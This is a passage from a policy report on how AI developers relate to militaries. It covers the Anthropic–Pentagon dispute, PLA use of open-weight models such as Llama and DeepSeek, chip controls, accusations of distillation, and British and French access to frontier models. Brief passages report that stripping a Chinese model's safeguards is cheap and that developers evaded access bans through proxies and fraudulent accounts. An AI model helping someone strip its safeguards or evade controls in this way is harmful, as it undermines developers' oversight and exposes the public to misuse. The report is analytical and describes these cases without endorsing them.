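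- The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which paused the case to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected it to appeal the August ruling as well.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

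Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a narrow way to rule for Anthropic without deciding whether the government had punished the company for its speech.

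### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's supporters argue that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. The America First Policy Institute adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

Suppose a warship has ninety seconds to deal with forty incoming drones and missiles, as well as a few aircraft that may have crews. The captain wants to let a language model assign the ship's weapons without asking a person each time. This might well fall under Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons, and there is no time to call the company. The Pentagon's argument is hard to answer here because the captain, unlike Anthropic, is accountable for the ship and knows the situation.

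But a lawful-use clause would not make the model better at the job. The ship might sink if Claude refused to answer or if it confidently misread the radar. The navy would need to know how often each happens, and Anthropic was warning it about this kind of mistake. So the example supports the Pentagon's right to decide, but it also shows why the Pentagon should want to hear the supplier's objections first.

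The Pentagon's position is harder to defend on surveillance. If the law allows an agency to buy phone-location records from data brokers, the agency could ask a model to identify everyone who attended a protest, read their online posts and write a profile of each person. This once required so many analysts that no agency would have attempted it, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. A lawful-use clause would permit it. No elected official, except perhaps the president, would have decided that this was acceptable, and voters might never find out if the work were classified. Anthropic's refusal at least started a public argument about this kind of surveillance.

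Anthropic's supporters argue that suppliers may choose what they sell and on what terms. That sounds reasonable when the terms forbid spying on protesters. But the same principle would apply if a developer's owner had factories in a country that attacked an American ally and, three months into the war, he forbade the Pentagon to use his model to defend the ally. He would be within his rights, and the Pentagon would have to rebuild its systems during the war.

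Anthropic's dispute differs mainly in timing from a case in which a supplier adds a restriction during a war. Anthropic's restrictions had applied since the Pentagon started using Claude, so officials knew about them before they came to depend on the model, and it was the Pentagon that wanted to change the terms. When a supplier adds a restriction during a war, the customer has no chance to consider it before depending on the product. A fair rule might let suppliers set limits before a sale but not tighten them while troops depend on the product. Even that rule works badly in a market with so few sellers, because if every frontier developer adopted the same restriction, the military would lose an option without a vote in Congress.

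None of this requires the government to punish a supplier it disagrees with. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic end and accepted the company's help in moving to another model. The government replied that this would not have kept Claude out of products that other contractors supply. That is a fair reason for a rule about subcontractors, but Lin noted that Michael never mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules seem to cover the problem.

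Punishing suppliers can also make them less honest. An engineer at a developer might discover that its model sometimes mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in night-time images. The 2025 contracts call for developers to brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, and the troops using the model would want to know. But in his memo, Michael counted an executive's private question about a military operation as a sign of hostility. After reading that, the developer's lawyers might well advise the engineer to say as little as possible.

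## China's military and its AI companies

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued. A Chinese developer would find it much harder to publicly refuse or sue China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But the PLA may seldom need a developer's agreement, because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A military unit or its contractor can download a model and use it without contacting the company that trained it.

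### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's strategy for drawing civilian technology into the armed forces. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, mainly to help the economy. The current strategy, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to his defence policy, works mostly in the other direction. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes the government's two aims as helping the PLA benefit from civilian inventions and getting outsiders to compete with the inefficient state arms makers.

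In practice, much of this resembles American contracting. PLA units publish requests and companies bid for the contracts. Winning one can lead to others that the PLA never advertises. The Pentagon also tries to attract companies that don't usually do defence work, and uses "other transaction agreements" partly for that purpose. China also gives subsidies and tax breaks to civilian firms that adapt their products for the military, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

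The legal differences are greater. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The US government can also put pressure on companies, as when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But Anthropic could discuss the dispute publicly and go to court, where a judge ruled against the government. Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, so a developer there has no comparable protection. When a Chinese company does not answer questions about military work, outsiders cannot tell whether it is not involved, is embarrassed or is forbidden to talk.

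### ChatBIT

The best-documented early case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Six Chinese researchers built it on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and described it in 2024. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at two universities in Beijing.

Zhang, Li and colleagues write in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024) that existing models made up too many facts to be trusted with military intelligence. They collected about 100,000 records of dialogue on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. In the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), Pomfret and Pang identify this as Llama 2. The first Llama seems more likely, because they date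 the model's release to February 2023, when Meta released the first version, and Zhang, Li and colleagues call it only "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract.

Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* links the project to a technique called low-rank adaptation. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. Retraining a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 means adjusting 25 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves that grid unchanged and trains two smaller ones, for example 5,000 by 8 and 8 by 5,000, whose product is added to the original. These contain only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many, so a small research group can afford to train them.

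The researchers tested ChatBIT and Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on military questions, and ChatBIT scored higher on every measure. The measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue would pick up the expected phrases, so a higher score is weak evidence that its answers are true. The researchers did give an example in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

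ChatBIT beat Vicuna on military questions, but this does not show that it is nearly as good as GPT-4. Some reports noted that it had beaten models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, a figure that comes from a claim about Vicuna's general performance. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is slightly unfair because fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, but she was right to doubt that the data had added much capability.

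Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized". Its terms prohibited military uses and espionage, but the company had few ways to enforce them against people who already had the weights. The paper did not specify whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

Other Chinese defence researchers also experimented with Llama. A team at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The jamming score rose by about 25 to 31%. But a simulated radar operator may be much easier to fool than a real one.

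### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

Chinese models soon gave the PLA less reason to use Llama. The developer DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for strong models that needed relatively little computing, and Chinese officials presented it as a step towards "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek over six months. Those documents are a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's purchasing site, where roughly 25,000 appear every day.

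McFaul and Bresnick, two CSET researchers, give more examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, as does a congressional investigation summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | Models | What the buyer wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for an office network that staff could adapt locally | IANS |
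| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
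| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for developing a command information system | IANS |
| May, probably 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access | IANS |

The purposes range from office work to cyberattack, and other documents contain requests for help with medical records, propaganda and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. Even the domestic models may be partly based on foreign ones. DeepSeek's best-known 70-billion-parameter model in May 2025 was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on answers from its own, larger model.

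Patent applications and research papers contain bolder claims. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions about small, slow, low-flying targets. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the figures measure only the system's speed, not the quality of its assessments.

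The state arms maker Norinco advertised a vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on support missions. A language model could plausibly interpret the vehicle's orders, but other software may well do the driving.

Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, reports that a state defence institute applied in December 2024 to patent a way of training a military model on intelligence from spies, intercepted signals and satellites. Such a model would be a more serious tool than ChatBIT, which was trained on material from the internet, but it was only a proposal.

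Chinese military researchers also criticise these models. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too big for small unmanned vehicles. They think V3 suits such vehicles better but is weaker at reasoning and sometimes generates dangerous tactics, such as attacking too many targets. Others worry about leaks and about officers relying on decisions they can't explain. Anthropic had a similar objection to autonomous weapons, but the published criticism in China came from military researchers rather than a developer.

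### Who supplies the PLA

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou studied the suppliers of military AI in general. They collected 2,857 notices of contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

- **State-owned companies** won the most valuable contracts, worth $747,340 on average. The electronics group CETC won 90, but few of these companies deal mainly in AI.
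- Universities and other **research institutions** won 423 contracts, averaging $161,438. Nearly half went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry.
- **Nontraditional vendors** made up 243 of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, averaging $170,048.

The study defines a nontraditional vendor as a company that does not report state ownership, which is a weak test of independence. The most successful such vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech. Its ultimate owners included executives of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that the United States sanctioned in 2019. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

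Still, the study suggests that fusion has brought in new suppliers without displacing the old ones. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most contracts for tools based on DeepSeek. These companies mostly adapt and install models that others trained, much as Palantir does for the Pentagon.

The sums are small. The 2,090 PLA notices that gave a value total $535.5 million over two years, for everything from drones to virtual-reality headsets, excluding classified purchases. By comparison, the four Pentagon agreements of 2025 could together be worth up to $800 million.

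*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a second CSET study, examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting. The units asked for tools to track ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, help officers choose targets and produce deepfakes. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. CSET's 2021 research used a sample of 343 contracts, listed in *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

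### What the records can prove

A request for proposals is good evidence that a unit wanted a tool and expected to pay for it. An award notice also identifies a company that agreed to supply it. Neither document shows that the tool was delivered, that it worked or that anyone used it in an operation. A patent application is weaker evidence, because the applicant may never build the invention. The congressional investigators, who could also draw on classified briefings, published no example of the PLA using DeepSeek in a live operation.

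The records leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. They could also overstate the military's interest in DeepSeek, which was fashionable in 2025, as a unit might have named it in a request because a commander had heard of it. Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation.

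The evidence about American forces is better because officials have discussed Maven publicly and insiders have talked to reporters. Without similar testimony from China, the safest conclusion is that many PLA units are experimenting with commercial language models, but how much the PLA relies on them in operations is unknown.

### Why an army does not need the developer

Suppose an air-defence unit wants a model to summarise its radar logs. Its contractor downloads Qwen from a public website, copies the weights to a drive and installs them on a network with no internet connection. The contractor then fine-tunes the model on old logs. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, might have a record of the download among many others, but it never receives the logs or the unit's questions. It also can't withdraw the model or cut off the unit's access to it.

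The May request for four families of models on an isolated network fits this pattern. Open weights also let the buyer compare models from several developers and replace one with another. The Pentagon has to negotiate with each developer to get the same choice among closed models.

A tender that asks for DeepSeek does not show that the company helped the military. A State Department spokesperson claimed that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but released no evidence. Claims Journal (2025) reported that a House committee alleged in April 2025 that DeepSeek had significant ties to the state through its owners, hardware suppliers and a research institute. Such ties would make cooperation easier but don't show that it happened. DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use.

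The evidence of direct contact is somewhat better for Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. According to the congressional report, people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The investigators had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not describe what was discussed. The visitors might have been planning operations, buying ordinary software or asking about security.

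Zhipu's models would interest such a bureau. In their foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite an American developer's finding that the newest could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. That was in September, five months after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The committees add that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The PLA, its adversaries and criminals can all now use the model without contacting Zhipu.

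### How Beijing steers developers

The Chinese government has more influence over what developers release than over who uses a model afterwards. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Officials check, for example, whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, such as a military running one on a closed network. Registration gives officials an early look at public models, as Executive Order 14409 does in the United States, but the Chinese requirement is compulsory and mainly concerned with political control.

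The government also influences developers through money. The House committees report that leading developers are losing heavily and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help sustain them. A developer that depends on this help has a strong reason to follow official priorities even without an order. The committees, whose chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, see a plan to make foreign customers dependent on cheap technology. Latecomers also commonly offer cheap open models to win users, and both explanations can be true.

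China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes how releasing models openly helps developers with limited computing power. Outsiders adopt and improve the models, which attracts more users, and developers can learn from one another's published work. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen.

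Beijing protects its AI researchers more closely than its model weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that US authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The instruction was reportedly not a formal ban, but a researcher whose employer depends on official goodwill would probably treat it as one.

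Chinese models may not stay open. Some developers' new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The House committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, but they do not describe a rule that has taken effect. Such a restriction would resemble what Washington did to Anthropic in June, except that foreigners could keep using the weights they already have.

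If developers stopped publishing weights altogether, the PLA would also lose its easiest source of new models. It would then have to make deals with the developers, and military-civil fusion would depend more on the state's power over those companies.

### American controls on chips

Developers cannot keep an army from using open weights, so US officials have tried to slow the training of new models by limiting China's access to chips. In September 2022 the Commerce Department banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. The PLA still wants such chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the two years before its report in which researchers at a PLA university and the Seven Sons referred to the A100, and 15 in which they referred to Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not determine whether the researchers had bought the Nvidia chips before the ban.

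Nvidia disputes that this matters. The company told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips create no new capability, and that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The PLA's requests show that at least some units were willing to use them. Many requests also require domestic technology, however, and Nvidia may be right that the Chinese military could manage without American chips.

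McFaul and Bresnick make a better argument for controls. As far as they know, commercial developers, not the Chinese government, train the country's most capable models, and many of those models were trained on American-designed chips. Slowing the developers would therefore slow the PLA too. The argument is sound for future models, but controls also hurt every Chinese user of AI, most of whom have nothing to do with the army. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

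Chinese developers could avoid the ban by renting chips in other countries. A company in Beijing can, for example, train a model remotely in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

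The rule could slow some developers considerably. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. But to enforce the rule, officials have to find out who is really renting the machines, and a Chinese customer could rent them through a company registered elsewhere. Even perfect enforcement would leave the PLA with the models it has already downloaded, which take far less computing to fine-tune and run than to train.

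### The dispute over copying

Chinese developers can use distillation to make up for scarce chips, because an American company has already paid for the computing behind the answers they copy. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of doing this in February 2026, and in April the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns". The House investigation began a week later, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

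Military researchers have also used the technique. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one, members of PLA Unit 96941 had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise computer code, then trained a smaller model on the summaries. They wanted a model that could work inside military networks because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that sorts social media posts.

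These are modest uses of old models. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, notes that Chinese journals publish work a year or two after it is done, so the papers probably understate what researchers can do now. But the total of 80 also includes ordinary distillation, in which engineers shrink a model, American or not, to fit on a drone or other small device. Developers everywhere do this with their own models.

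Cheung also describes an experiment in which Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. These answers could be a sign of copying, but a model could also pick up such statements from ordinary training data, because the internet is full of text written by American chatbots. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. The watermarks would be stronger evidence if the government published them.

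American developers are the first line of defence against copying. Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. Yet the House committees write that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to get around such barriers. The committees want the government to share more threat information with companies and to penalise those who copy. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk tasks in critical infrastructure, which would protect American systems but would not keep American capabilities from the PLA.

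Beijing rejects the accusations, calling them AI "hegemonism" and arguing that American companies do similar things. Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whom Cheung quotes, argues that American companies can hardly enforce their bans on distillation because copyright protects expression, not function. Han proposes that China let its developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object. Even if China passed such a law, it could not make Anthropic or OpenAI answer Chinese developers' queries.

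## Britain and France: relying on foreign developers or backing a domestic one

Britain and France each have nuclear weapons, capable intelligence services and a strong record in AI research, but neither has a developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. The British government relies mostly on American developers and tries to keep close ties with them so that it can examine new models early. France's armed forces also buy American technology, but they have an agreement to use language models from Mistral, a Paris developer founded in 2023, on French-controlled computers.

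### What Britain's memoranda promise

In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February (*Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*), OpenAI in July (*Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*) and Google DeepMind in December (*Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*).

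| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore tools that help people find government information and services | Look for uses across government, possibly including defence and security | Explore a government version of Gemini and develop one based on England's school curriculum |
| Research and infrastructure | Explore ways to advance science and secure the AI supply chain | Possibly help to develop data centres and research facilities | Give British scientists priority access to its scientific models |
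| Work with the AI Security Institute | Continue joint research on capabilities and risks | Possibly share more technical information | Give "priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Duration | None given | None given | 36 months |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

Most of these are promises to explore something or work together on it. The government promises little in return. It does not commit to buying anything, and the Google DeepMind memorandum rules out any advantage for the company in bidding for future contracts. That memorandum is also the only one that mentions access to models, but it does not specify which models or how long before release access would begin.

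A binding contract would give Britain a stronger claim, but it might not make its access to models much more secure. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off within hours. Defying the order could have led to criminal charges, and Anthropic would have been very unlikely to risk those to keep a promise to DSIT.

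OpenAI's memorandum supports Britain's goal of building "sovereign AI in the UK", partly through data centres. A British data centre would bring investment and might help keep sensitive data in the country. But the June order applied to foreigners wherever they were, so British users could lose access to an American model even if it ran on computers in Britain.

DSIT has since chosen Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which will first help people find jobs and training. Officials were already using OpenAI's GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to policy proposals, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Losing access to either company's model would be inconvenient, but officials could replace it with another or do the work by hand.

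### American systems in British defence

The armed forces would find it harder to switch. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a cloud system that can run without an internet connection. The same month it announced a partnership with Palantir, worth up to £750 million over five years, to develop AI for uses including military planning and targeting. NATO had bought a version of Palantir's Maven earlier that year.

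An air-gapped system offers some protection against a sudden withdrawal of service, but Britain would still depend on American companies for repairs and newer versions. The ministry has said little about which language models its forces use on these systems, so it is hard to judge how much they would lose.

### Testing models before release

Above all, Britain wants American developers to let it examine their models before release. The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, does this work. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and attracting excellent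 technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

Developers get free testing from specialists and can fix the problems they find. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also describes plans to do research together, sharing data and publishing jointly, with early work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

If, for example, the institute finds that an unreleased model can break into a type of server that many hospitals use, the developer can strengthen the safeguards and British officials can warn the hospitals before criminals get the model. When testing starts only on release day, any warning comes after criminals can already use the model.

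However, the institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, and its temporary access to the models it tests does not give the rest of the British government a right to use them.

### The White House's request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Only American organisations got the model, though Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

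The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute still worked closely with companies, "including Anthropic". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models.

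On 24 September, Politico reported a likely explanation: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

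A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official gave "because they're American companies" as another reason for the request and said it was the policy for every new frontier model.

A head start for American defenders has some value, but British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and a delay gives them less time to prepare. The extra risk from one allied tester may also be small. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

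It is less clear whether this had always been the policy. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in early September, the same week it did not get to test Mythos 5.1. It had also tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June. Both cases would fit the policy if American officials had finished their own tests first. Otherwise, either the policy was newer than the official suggested or officials had applied it unevenly.

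The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic and OpenAI had launched these models on 22 September, so the institute could presumably have used them as an ordinary customer by the time of Politico's report. That would be worse than its usual access, because developers often give government testers versions with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was the bigger loss because the public could not use it at all.

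Politico and Bloomberg described the White House's intervention as a request, though Butcher calls it an order. No report identifies a legal power behind it, but the administration may not have needed one after what had happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

### How Britain regained access

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington to reverse its position, and The Telegraph reported on 11 October that he had succeeded. According to a Reuters summary of that report, published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the Trump administration.

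Narayan confirmed the change the next day. He credited close work with the US and a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he also told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

He was right to be cautious, because Britain got its access back through diplomacy and none of the reports describes a new legal right to it. Good relations had not prevented the interruption either. The two governments had called each other their "most trusted security and defense partners" in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, which also provided for a partnership between the institute and CAISI, the American testing body.

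The British government is finding more uses for frontier models. Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, and said two pilots using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. The heads of Britain's main intelligence agencies had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI against sensitive infrastructure. If the task force relies on American models, another interruption would affect Britain's defences as well as its testing.

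On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists plans to share information about frontier models, exchange staff and coordinate tests. This could let the two countries divide the work and learn from each other's results. But neither government can make OpenAI or Anthropic supply a model that the US government wants them to withhold.

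Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that would include independent checks on AI. Britain plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027, according to a November 2026 statement from the Prime Minister's Office. If the United States signed, British officials could cite the agreement the next time Washington held back a model. However, Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Even if he signed, an agreement on principles would not necessarily entitle British testers to access a particular model.

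Parliament could go further and require developers to submit their models before selling them in Britain. This would make a reluctant developer comply. But if the US government forbade American developers to submit their models, they would probably give up British customers rather than break American law.

### France's agreement with Mistral

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement it had reached with Mistral the previous month. All the armed services and the ministry's departments can use it to obtain Mistral's models, software and technical help. So can several public bodies linked to defence, including the atomic energy commission and the national aerospace research centre. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so not all these organisations necessarily use Mistral's models. The ministry did not announce a price.

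The models run on infrastructure under French control, so when an officer asks one to summarise a report, the text does not have to pass through a foreign company's computers. The ministry can also keep using any model it has a copy of on its own machines, even if Mistral goes bankrupt or gets a foreign owner.

The Pentagon has similar protection when it runs Claude on an air-gapped network. When they want the next version, the Pentagon and the French ministry can each deal with a developer under their own country's law, which Britain cannot do with Anthropic. French law lets the government requisition goods and services in a serious national emergency, and a 2023 military planning law widened this power. France could probably use it to compel Mistral's help, although nothing suggests that it has needed to.

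The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. The ministry created it in 2024, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year, to develop military AI and help the services adopt it. Its own engineers can adapt models to military data and judge whether they work. If AMIAD does the work that Palantir does for the Pentagon, France should find it easier to switch from Mistral to another developer.

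The ministry has not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral placed any limits on military use. The company does not seem opposed to military work in general, since in February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, to develop AI models for military systems.

Many of Mistral's models have open weights, so the ministry could have used those without an agreement, as Chinese military units do with DeepSeek. The agreement adds technical help and access to products that Mistral does not give away. It also brings revenue to a developer that France wants to keep.

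### Public support and foreign dependence

The French state has supported Mistral in other ways. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, has invested in the company since its first funding round in 2023. Later that year, France joined Germany and Italy in pressing for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, as Mistral wanted. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron urged the public to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

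But most of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025, in its largest round of the year, came from abroad. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%. Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also took part, as did Bpifrance. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, while a share sale the next month valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

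Foreign shareholders could press Mistral to favour other customers or accept a foreign buyer, though they cannot take back a model that the French ministry has installed. France screens foreign investments in AI and could block an American takeover, but it would then have to help raise the money that the buyer had offered.

Mistral also depends on American chips. In June 2025 it announced plans for a computing service with 18,000 Nvidia chips. AMIAD's supercomputer for classified work, which the ministry opened near Paris that September, uses Nvidia chips too.

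Washington could therefore slow France down by restricting chip exports, but the effect would be more gradual than that of the June order. The chips already in French data centres would keep working, but as they wore out or became too slow, Mistral would have trouble training larger models and the ministry would have trouble serving more users. France would have months or years to negotiate or find other suppliers, whereas users of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a few hours. Europe also has some means of retaliation, since ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, but retaliating would damage European industry too.

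### Access or assurance

Jones reports that the June shutdown led to fears abroad that countries could lose the most advanced models without warning. These fears were reasonable, because the order made no exception for allies. Narayan's remark in October shows that at least one European government still doubted its access would last, even after Washington had restored it.

The shutdown strengthened the case for a domestic developer, but using a weaker model also carries risks. Stanford HAI counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. Even a small lag can matter in computer security. Claude Mythos Preview was far better at building attacks than Anthropic's next-best model, so a country limited to the weaker model would have missed much of what its attackers might soon be able to do.

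Whether a foreign or domestic model is the better choice depends on the task. An army unit that translates intercepted messages needs a competent model that will keep working even if its allies disagree about a war. Mistral's models may well be good enough for this, and suddenly losing access to a model would be dangerous. A team that searches government software for flaws has more reason to use the strongest model it can get, because its fixes will remain in place even if it loses access after three months.

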